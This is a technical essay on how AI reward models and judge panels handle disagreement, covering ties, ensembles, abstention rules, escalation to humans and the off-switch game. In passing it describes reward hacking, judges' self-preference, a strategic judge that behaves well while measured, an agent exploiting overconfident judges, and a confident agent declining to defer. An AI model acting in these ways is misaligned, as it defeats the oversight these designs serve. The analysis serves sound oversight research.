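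If a share *p* of annotators prefer *y*, the slope of the average loss with respect to the score difference *d* is σ(*d*) − *p*, where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) is the predicted share. The scores stop changing when the predicted share equals *p*. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 60–40 split gives about 0.41. Every split therefore corresponds to a score difference, and no value is reserved for "no verdict".

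With more than two responses, each response has one score that must serve in all its comparisons. At the minimum of the loss, if the developer compares every pair equally often, each response *y* satisfies

Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Σ *P*(*y* preferred to *z*),

where both sums run over the other responses *z*. The right-hand side is the Borda score of *y*, up to a constant factor. If every response is also compared with itself, which adds one half to each side, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every response. A higher Borda score therefore always goes with a higher reward. This is the proof of the Borda result, and it also shows how a disagreement can vanish, since only the totals have to match.

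In the example with 23 voters, the fitted scores are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. They predict that 51% of voters would choose C over B, but 57% choose B. They also predict that 56% would choose B over A, but 52% choose A. The scores reverse two of the three majorities and don't show that there was a cycle.

Halpern and colleagues note that when developers train on majority labels instead, the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins, replaces the Borda count. In the cycle, A, B and C win one each, so they all get the same score, just as they would if nobody preferred any response to another.

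For a single pair, majority labels have the opposite effect. A 51–49 split should produce a score difference of only 0.04, but if the label records only the winner, *p* becomes 1 and the difference keeps growing until training stops. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, criticise giving preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 the same label, because the resulting model is badly calibrated.

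A small difference in score can have a large effect later. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the response's score and β is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. If β is 50, a score difference of 0.04 multiplies the odds between two responses by about seven.

Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual votes behind the published labels in two datasets of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed more than mildly on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Response length was the most common cause, a factor in 38% and 44% of the disagreements examined, respectively. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%.

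The researchers then trained reward models on these comparisons. One was a regression model fitted to HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other. A developer who saw only the scores would have had little reason to suspect that the annotators had disagreed.

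As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. It scored 0.16 higher than standard models at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model can return a score along with a signal that people disagree, so the developer does not have to choose between a verdict and a null.

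Two studies on classifying items, rather than scoring responses, also support keeping annotators' disagreement in the training data. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), training on the full distribution of annotators' labels brought predictions closer to that distribution than training on majority votes, with an average divergence of 0.36 against 0.57. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these as "none". The model trained with the disagreement kept found 71% of implicit cases, against 61% for the model trained without it, although the two models also had different training objectives.

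### Dropping a comparison or calling it a tie

A developer who wants nulls in the training data has to decide how they will affect the scores. The simplest choice is to delete the comparisons that produce them, since nobody needs a verdict on any particular one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models under changing preferences, describes removing pairs with equal scores because they give no clear signal. This can remove much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) started with 3,600 comparisons of answers to legal questions and kept 1,220 after discarding ties.

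A dropped pair has a slope of zero, so it does not change the scores. If the developer keeps the pair and labels it one half, the slope becomes σ(*d*) − 1/2. This is positive when *y* has the higher score and negative when *y′* does, so training pulls the two scores together. Two older statistical models, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), assign ties their own probability and also pull the scores together, with different strengths.

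The table shows how much a single comparison pushes the difference *d*. A positive number means the scores move apart, and a negative number means they move closer together. The last two rows use settings under which equally good responses tie half the time.

| Label | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* wins | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
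| One half | 0 | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tie (Davidson) | 0 | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| Tie (Rao–Kupper) | 0 | −0.37 | −0.67 | −0.94 |

A tie label is a claim that the responses are equally good. That may be right when annotators see no difference, but when they are firmly divided, it trains the model to treat the choice as unimportant.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested these choices in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For one translation task, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

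Ordinary DPO needs a winner in each pair, so the researchers labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner. Adding these pairs made the trained model worse than using clear pairs alone. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, performance no longer dropped, and the trained model stayed closer to the original. This is fairly direct evidence against forcing a result in training, at least when the options differ very little.

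Dropping the ties also made the model worse at recognising them. On new examples, a model trained only on clear pairs recognised 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the tied ones. It tended to express near-certain preferences between translations that were almost equally good. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both kinds, recognised 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the tied ones. If a developer removes every contested comparison from the training data, the model can still form strong preferences in contested cases, and those preferences may be arbitrary.

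Later results are mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable differences in score, and that a loss with an explicit tie outcome keeps these differences near zero. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with labelling them one half in models that learn to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties lowered a simple baseline's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. The ties were exact, meaning both predictions were equally far from the truth, so the results do not show what to do when people disagree.

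### Taking the lowest score in an ensemble

When several reward models score the same response, the developer can avoid a null by combining their scores cautiously. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early test of this approach. Overoptimization happens when training raises a model's scores without improving its responses, because the model has learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The ensembles remained stable through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning when 25% of the labels in the reward models' training data were wrong, and the benefit persisted at 35%.

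Developers usually combine the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that these are all versions of one formula. For scores *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the combined reward is

−*t* log[(e^(−*r*₁/*t*) + … + e^(−*r*ₖ/*t*)) / *k*].

A very large *t* gives the mean and a very small *t* gives the lowest score. In between, the result is approximately the mean minus variance/(2*t*), and exactly that if the scores are normally distributed.

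Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1, and the other two flag a problem and give it 0:

| Setting | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large *t* | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *t* = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| *t* = 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| *t* close to 0 | 0 | falls without limit |

At *t* = 0.1 the approximation gives the response a lower reward than any of the ten models did. Hahami and colleagues warn that this can happen when the scores form two clusters, as they do when reward models firmly disagree.

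Taking the lowest score gives every reward model a veto, much like the unanimity rules for panels, but it returns a number instead of an abstention. A response that one model scores low gets the same reward as a response that all ten score equally low. This is useful when any one model might detect a dangerous flaw that the rest miss, but less useful when the model with the lowest score is wrong. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the lowest score did worse than the mean because the ensemble was too small or its members too similar.

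Averaging also has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training against a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close on average, and uses this to explain why averaging several reward models helps. But averaging can only remove errors that the models do not share.

Shared errors also cause trouble for any null that depends on disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each judge's error into a part common to all judges and a part that differs between them. Averaging reduces only the part that differs, which is also the only part that makes judges disagree. If five judges' errors each have a variance of 1, their formulas give:

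| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the average score | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected disagreement (variance across judges) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Equivalent number of independent judges | 5 | 1.7 |

The correlated panel has three times the error variance and half the disagreement, so a rule that abstains on disagreement would abstain less often with the worse panel. The errors do more harm when the developer selects for high scores. If the developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, the bound on the average amount by which that score overstates quality rises from about 1.05 to 1.82 with the correlated panel, assuming normally distributed errors. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared part of the error from the judges' scores alone, so the developer needs an outside check, such as a test with a known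 answer.

### Withholding reward from contested responses

In reinforcement learning, a null can attach to a single response instead of a comparison. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The effect of a null therefore depends on the other responses in the group.

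Take four responses. The judges agree that two are good (reward 1) and one is bad (reward 0), but they split 3–2 in favour of the fourth. Here are the advantages under different treatments of that fourth response:

| Treatment of the split | Two good responses | Bad response | Contested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority (reward 1) | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Score the null as 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
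| Score the null as ½ | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| Leave it out | +0.71 | −1.41 | none |
| Replace it with the mean of the others | +0.82 | −1.63 | 0 |

Scoring the null as zero penalizes the contested response as heavily as the one every judge rejected. Over many prompts, this would teach the model to avoid anything that divides the judges, including good answers that one judge misunderstands. A score of one half is still a mild penalty, because it is below this group's average. In a group with two bad responses and one good one, the same score would give the contested response an advantage of +0.30.

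Leaving the response out, or giving it the mean of the others' scores, neither rewards nor penalizes it directly, though its probability can still change as training changes the probabilities of the others. This is the closest equivalent to a null outcome, but it spares bad responses as well as good ones. A model that learned to write bad answers that split the judges would avoid the −1.41 penalty that a plainly bad answer receives.

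Some systems score nulls as zero. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), an AI judge has to return its scores in a fixed format, and if the software cannot read the output, the response gets a reward of zero. This prevents the model from gaining reward by confusing the judge, but a judge's formatting mistake can also count against a good response.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the neutral treatment. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions, with two AI judges scoring each response against a list of criteria. When the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers replaced the reward with the mean of the rest of the group. They then measured performance on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

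| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.257 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Mean of two judges | 0.307 |
| Mean of two judges, contested responses neutralised | 0.347 |

Neutralising about 5% of the responses moved the ensemble from below the best single judge to slightly above it. Also giving more weight to confident judges raised the best score to 0.364. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best ensemble beat the best single judge by much less, 0.412 to 0.406. The medical result is good evidence that a null can help in training when splits are rare. But Liu and colleagues chose the disagreement threshold by trying several values, and a panel that split on a third of its responses would lose far more of its training signal.

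If every response to a prompt gets a null, there may be no signal left. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *JURY-RL*, when training models on mathematics without an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer goes to Lean, a program that checks proofs. If Lean verifies the answer, the attempts that reached it get a reward of 1. If verification fails and every attempt gets zero, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Rewarding the most common answer anyway would let training continue, but it could make the model increasingly confident in a common mistake.

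Their solution penalises the unverified majority answer and bases the other answers' rewards on how common each is among the remaining attempts. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12, two answer 10 and one answers 7. With the penalty setting at 0.5, each 12 gets about −0.12, each 10 gets +0.30 and the 7 gets −0.01. The rewards add up to zero, but training now favours 10, which is also unverified.

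Across three language models, Chen and colleagues' method achieved about the same accuracy on a single attempt as training with correct answers. But verification can also fail because the software mistranslates the problem or cannot find a proof in time. In those cases, the model is penalised even though 12 may be correct.

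## The case for abstaining on expected cost

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about voters who want different results and may lie to get them. An AI judge may instead have no stake in the result but sometimes make mistakes. If a panel consists of such judges, the theorem gives no reason to abstain, and a developer should abstain on a split only when doing so has a lower expected cost than following the majority.

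### Voters or instruments

In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) treat judges purely as instruments. The researchers measure how much each extra judge reduces the panel's prediction error on labelled examples, given the judges already on it, and drop any judge that only repeats what the others report. On one benchmark of paired responses, calling an average of about 3.5 of the seven judges per case gave 73% accuracy, against 67% for all seven. Dropping redundant judges makes sense if they are instruments, but it would be wrong if they were voters, because nobody should lose a vote for always voting the same way as a neighbour.

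The main evidence that AI judges have something like interests is that they favour their own outputs. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) calls this "self-preferencing", a bias that can distort model comparisons. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 2,245 applicant profiles in 24 occupations. AI evaluators favoured applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of the applications' quality, with a measured bias of 67% to 82%.

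That is a serious fault, but it may not be strategic, since a judge might simply give higher marks to writing that resembles its own. The theorem would matter only if the judge misreported its assessment to help the option it prefers win. A developer could test for this by showing a judge the same case under different vote-counting rules. A strategic judge would sometimes change its vote when the rule changed, while one that only favors familiar prose would not.

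The remedies differ as well. If an agent and three of its five judges come from the same model family, the developer should replace some of the judges, because abstaining on splits would not remove the bias. A judge with real goals would be harder to deal with, since it might behave well while the developer measures its error rate and then change its behavior. The calculations below assume that measured error rates stay the same in use.

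### Chow's rule

According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer in 1957. Suppose a panel's favoured answer is right with probability *p*, an error costs *L* and abstaining costs *c*. Deciding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so the panel should abstain when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

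If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the panel should decide only when it is at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above this threshold doesn't matter, because 88% and 96% lead to the same action. With two possible answers, the panel should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time.

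In oversight, the two kinds of error usually have different costs. Let *u* be the probability that an action is unsafe, *A* the loss from allowing an unsafe action and *B* the loss from blocking a safe one. Allowing has an expected loss of *uA* and blocking has one of (1 − *u*)*B*. Abstaining is cheapest when both exceed *c*, which means

*c*/*A* < *u* < 1 − *c*/*B*.

If wrongly deleting a database costs 100, wrongly blocking a deletion costs 2 and a review costs 1, the panel should escalate for review when the chance that the deletion is harmful is between 1% and 50%.

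### Five judges who are each right 80% of the time

The five independent judges in the jury example, each right 80% of the time, err on 5.8% of cases under majority rule. If a verdict needs four votes, they are right on 73.7% of cases, wrong on 0.7% and undecided on 25.6%. Here is how reliable each kind of vote is:

| Vote | Share of cases | Majority is wrong | Perfect reviews needed to avoid one error |
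|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 1,025 |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 20% | 5 |

A 3–2 majority is exactly as reliable as one judge, because two votes on each side cancel out. Escalating these cases to a perfect reviewer takes five reviews for each error avoided.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that if the first answer is right with probability *q* and the reviewer errs at rate *r*, review lowers the expected loss only when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. For a 3–2 split *q* is 0.8, so escalation pays only if

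*c* < (0.2 − *r*)*L*.

| Reviewer's error rate on splits | Final decisions that are wrong | Reviews per error avoided | Review pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 5 | 20% of *L* |
| 5% | 2.0% | 6.7 | 15% of *L* |
| 10% | 3.2% | 10 | 10% of *L* |
| 15% | 4.5% | 20 | 5% of *L* |
| 20% | 5.8% | none avoided | never |

If an error costs $1,000 and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, a review is worth up to $100. The developer should measure the reviewer's error rate on cases that split the judges, since those may also be hard for people.

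The developer can use the same reasoning to decide how large a majority to require, which depends on the cost of a review relative to the cost of an error. With perfect reviewers, the panel should follow a bare majority if a review costs more than 20% as much as an error, require four votes if it costs between 1.5% and 20% as much, and require all five if it costs between 0.1% and 1.5% as much. Below 0.1%, a person should review everything.

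The case for abstaining also depends on how accurate the judges are. In Dussert's proposed system, a case goes to a human when the judges' scores differ by more than a set limit. Dussert leaves testing this rule to future work, but reports that four small judges agreed with reference annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would split 3–2 on 58% of cases. If those cases went to people, each review would prevent more errors than it would with better judges, but people would have to review more than half of all cases.

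These figures treat a 3–2 vote to allow and a 3–2 vote to block as equally doubtful, which is wrong if most actions are harmless. Suppose only 2% are unsafe, with the same judges and the earlier costs of 100, 2 and 1:

| Votes to block | Chance that the action is unsafe | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | allow |
| 1 | 0.03% | allow |
| 2 | 0.5% | allow |
| 3 | 7.5% | escalate |
| 4 | 57% | block |
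| 5 | 95% | block |

The majority is still wrong in 20% of all 3–2 splits, but almost all of those errors occur when it votes to block. If the panel escalates only the 3–2 votes to block, it sends 5.4% of cases to a person instead of 25.6%. A rule that abstains on every split, on the principle that a divided panel should give no answer, would waste about four-fifths of its reviews here.

Adding judges may also be cheaper than asking a person. If the developer adds two independent judges after a 3–2 split and follows the majority of all seven, the error rate on those cases falls from 20% to 10.4%. Judges with similar training would help less, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

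A rule that escalates only split verdicts also misses mistakes the judges share. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) reports 46 accepted cases in which the system wrongly recorded that no match existed. Reviewing only the judges' disagreements would have missed all of them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) offers a risk score that can flag a verdict despite strong agreement, partly by checking how sensitive the verdict is to small changes in the input.

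### Setting an error limit instead of a price

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for abstaining, and developers often don't have one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the developer sets a maximum error rate for the cases the system decides, and the system decides as many as it can within that limit. The share it decides is its coverage, which is 100% minus the null rate. A developer whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases could cap the null rate instead.

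All these approaches depend on good estimates of confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong. AI judges are often overconfident, so recent work has focused on estimating confidence and checking it against human labels.

### "Trust or Escalate"

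*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; ICLR 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind. A judge model compares two responses and is meant to pick the one that most human annotators prefer. If it is not confident enough, it passes the comparison to a stronger model. If the strongest model is not confident either, the system abstains.

To estimate confidence, the researchers simulate several annotators. They show the judge up to five example comparisons with one person's choices, get its verdict on the new pair, and repeat this with examples from up to five people. They then average the probabilities for each response across these runs and use the larger average as the confidence. If the verdict changes with the examples, confidence is low.

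This worked much better than asking the model how sure it was. On AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons of chatbot answers, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people fell from about 0.22 to 0.10. But when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random labels, the gap was only 0.11. Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the examples, and only a little from imitating real people's disagreements.

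The developer then chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with humans, and collects about 500 human-labelled comparisons for calibration. The method starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons that pass. From this it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for sampling error. It keeps lowering the threshold and stops before the limit goes above 15%. For example, if 200 comparisons pass and the judge gets 20 wrong, the observed rate is 10% but the upper limit is about 13%, which meets a target of 85% but not one of 90%.

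The resulting guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90% over the choice of calibration data, the judge agrees with people on at least the target share of the cases it decides. It does not cover any single case or how many cases the judge will decide.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on 1,000 random splits of the data. TL;DR contains summaries, and Chatbot Arena contains users' conversations with chatbots:

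| Dataset and target | Method | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| TL;DR, 90% | GPT-4 abstains when its confidence is below 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| TL;DR, 90% | Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | GPT-4 abstains when its confidence is below 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
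| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Calibrated cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade met its guarantee, but by abstaining on 44% of the summaries and 37% of the conversations. With a target of 80% on Chatbot Arena, a cheaper version decided 77.6% of cases for about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 on everything. The guarantee also held in more than 90% of runs when the calibration and test data came from different chatbots.

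The Chatbot Arena results allow a rough estimate of how many errors abstaining could avoid. GPT-4 with the same prompts agreed with people 78.5% of the time, so it made 21.5 errors per 100 cases. The cascade decided 63.2 of every 100 cases and agreed with people on 85.8% of those, so it made about 9 errors and left 36.8 cases undecided. If a perfect reviewer settled the undecided cases, about one error would be avoided for every three reviews.

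No single person is a perfect reviewer here, because the standard is what most people prefer. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five opinions on each case, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases where the system abstained, against 90.2% on the cases it decided. The system was therefore abstaining on questions that also divide people, which is a point in its favour. But if one annotator reviewed each undecided case and was wrong 18.5% of the time, the price would rise to between six and seven reviews per error avoided. (The 81.5% comes from a run with a stricter target, so this is only approximate.)

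### Later tests and extensions

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the experiment with newer judges and a target of 85%. The method should have met the target in at least 90% of runs:

| Cascade | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
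| Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | 72.8% | 37.0% | 74.0% | 59.0% |

Jin and colleagues argue that the method relies on agreement rising with confidence, which does not always happen. They trained a small network to rank cases by how likely the judge is to agree with people. This raised every figure in the table, but HH-RLHF reached only 51.6% with the better cascade. People labeled that dataset by choosing the more helpful and harmless response, so it is the closest of the four to safety oversight. Developers should not assume that a guarantee from chatbot comparisons will hold for safety oversight.

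Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler measure of confidence. They show the judge both responses in both orders and average the two probabilities, so a judge that always prefers the first response scores near 50%. For an error limit of 10%, each correct verdict on the calibration data adds 0.1 to a total, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. This keeps the expected error rate, averaged over calibration sets, below the limit, a weaker guarantee than Jung and colleagues give.

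On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with AI assistants, coverage fell sharply as the limit tightened:

| Error limit | Decided by Qwen2.5-7B | Decided by Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |

These are small, fairly old models, and stronger judges should decide more cases. But the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, and Badshah and colleagues warn that strategic behaviour by models could weaken the guarantee. An agent that learns which requests make the judges overconfident would break that assumption.

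Before abstaining, a judge can look for more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an unsure judge searches the web and tries again. With an error limit of 20%, this raised one judge's coverage of a set of factual questions from 7% to 82%. Searching made judges less certain in 14–29% of cases, and the system could still abstain on those. The paper mentions human review as the last step but does not implement it. For an agent's database request, the equivalent would be checking the access logs before waking an engineer.

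*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantees to more than two responses. Its system first makes a shortlist that probably contains the response people prefer, then picks one or abstains. The shortlist is based on measured errors, unlike shortlists in voting theory, so it does not matter whether a judge could gain by lying.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* why a developer should find out what causes the ties. They had a Qwen model judge each pair of responses four times, using two prompts and both orders, and the system abstained unless one verdict was the most common. Removing the randomness from the model's answers cut wrong verdicts by 12.8 percentage points but raised abstentions by 14.7 points. They estimate that the change reduces the total loss if an abstention counts as less than 0.87 of an error,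 although the data firmly support this only below about 0.17.

The change also raised the share of 2–2 ties from 19% to 39%. Across five datasets, in 905 of 929 such ties, the judge had on all four calls chosen whichever response came first. A person who received these cases might assume that the judge had found good arguments on both sides, when it had mostly responded to the order. The ties were still somewhat useful, because they increased mainly on pairs where the judge's preference had already been weak.

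### The off-switch game

Chow's rule specifies when a developer should want a machine to defer, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when the machine itself would have a reason to. In the paper's model, a robot has the same goals as a human but is uncertain what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

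Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth zero. Acting has an expected value of E[*U*]. If the human always allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, deferring has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)]. Deferring is never worse in expectation than acting or switching off, and it is better than both whenever the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

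The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose deleting a database is worth 1 if nobody needs it and −10 if somebody does, and the human gives the wrong answer at the same rate in both cases:

| Agent's belief that nobody needs it | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 34% of the time |
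| 99.5% | 0.945 | 0.995 | 5% of the time |

If asking also carries a penalty of 0.2, the 95% limit falls from 34% to 21%, and the more confident agent should never ask. By the same argument, agents have less reason to defer as they become more accurate, or believe they have. An agent that is confident and wrong would calculate that asking isn't worthwhile, so a developer who worries about such agents should require escalation regardless of the agent's estimate.

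The game supports deferring to a human when the decision-maker is uncertain, whether or not a panel splits. The argument for asking a human is strong when five judges vote 5–0 but each is nearly undecided, and weak when two judges dissent for reasons the developer knows to be mistaken. The basic game also assumes that waiting for the human does no harm, but waiting does do harm when an agent is trying to repair a failing server.

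## How often AI panels fail to agree, and what their agreement is worth

Whether it is practical for a developer to escalate every split depends on the panel's null rate, and the same votes can give very different null rates under different voting rules. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven companies label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, so requiring unanimity would have given a null rate of 68%. Choosing the most popular label would have reduced the null rate to 1.1%, because only 11 pairs ended in a tie for that label.

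These pairs were hard for people too. A hundred annotators had labelled each pair, and at least 80 agreed on only 179 pairs. An agent's routine requests would probably split a panel less often.

The three newer judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) mark individual assertions as passed or failed. Claude passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 passed 41.7%. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed the most, but they still split on 11.1% of assertions. Claude and Gemini must have split on at least 21.8%, the difference between their pass rates, so a unanimity rule would have given no verdict on at least that share. Much of this disagreement seems to come from Gemini being stricter. A developer could address that by deciding once how strict the judges should be, instead of asking a person about each case.

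Judges can also keep the null rate low by not abstaining when they should. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave three AI judges factual claims with evidence and let them answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". The dataset labels 150 of the claims as conflicting, but the panel's majority verdict was "supported" or "refuted" for 28 of them (18.7%). The judges were unanimous in about half of these cases, and in the rest two judges outvoted one that had reported the conflict.

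One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

Four newer judges, tested one at a time, made the same kind of error on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims. Their prompt included a detailed description of the "conflicting" label, an instruction not to pick a side in such cases and three examples. When Xu asked two of these judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided, they identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Asking about conflict separately may work better than just adding a "no verdict" option. However, nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings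 of the evidence.

### Unanimous juries for database queries

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the strictest voting rule on AI-written code. They first had 15 open models write MySQL database queries for 82 requests about an online shop, ranging from simple lookups to nested queries. They ran each query alongside a human-written reference query on ten databases with different contents, and counted the model's query as correct only if its results matched the reference on all ten.

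The six most accurate models then became the judges. Each had written one query per request, which gave 492 candidates. A judge saw the request, the database structure and the candidate query, and voted "correct" or "incorrect". Ullah and Serwadda evaluated all 63 possible committees of one to six judges. A committee accepted a query only if every member voted "correct", and any other query would go to a person.

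Each committee was measured on the share of correct queries it accepted (true acceptance) and the share of wrong queries it accepted (false acceptance). Youden's J is true acceptance minus false acceptance. It is 1 for a perfect committee and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong queries at the same rate.

| Judges | True acceptance | False acceptance | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 100% for some judges, much lower for others | above 60% for some of the most lenient judges | just below 0.4 at best |
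| 2 or 3 | just under 100% for the best committees | below about 60% for the best committees | slightly higher at best |
| 4 or 5 | lower | low and fairly uniform | similar for most committees |
| 6 | continues the trend | continues the trend | continues the trend |

Adding a judge to a committee that requires unanimity can't raise its rate of true or false acceptance, because the new judge can only veto. The committee becomes more useful if false acceptance falls faster than true acceptance.

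If judges each accept 60% of wrong queries and err independently, two judges should both accept 36% of them, and three should all accept 22%. The best pairs and triples did much worse. They accepted nearly all correct queries and their J was not far above 0.4, so they must have accepted roughly half or more of the wrong ones. These rates may be imprecise because five of the six models answered almost all the requests correctly and produced few wrong queries.

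Larger committees are safer but send more correct queries to people. Suppose 90% of queries are correct. A lenient committee that accepts 95% of the correct queries and 55% of the wrong ones would send 9% of all queries to a person, and 6% of the queries it accepted would be wrong. A strict committee that accepts 75% of the correct queries and 20% of the wrong ones would lower that error rate to about 3%, but it would send 30.5% of all queries to a person, and about three-quarters of those would be correct.

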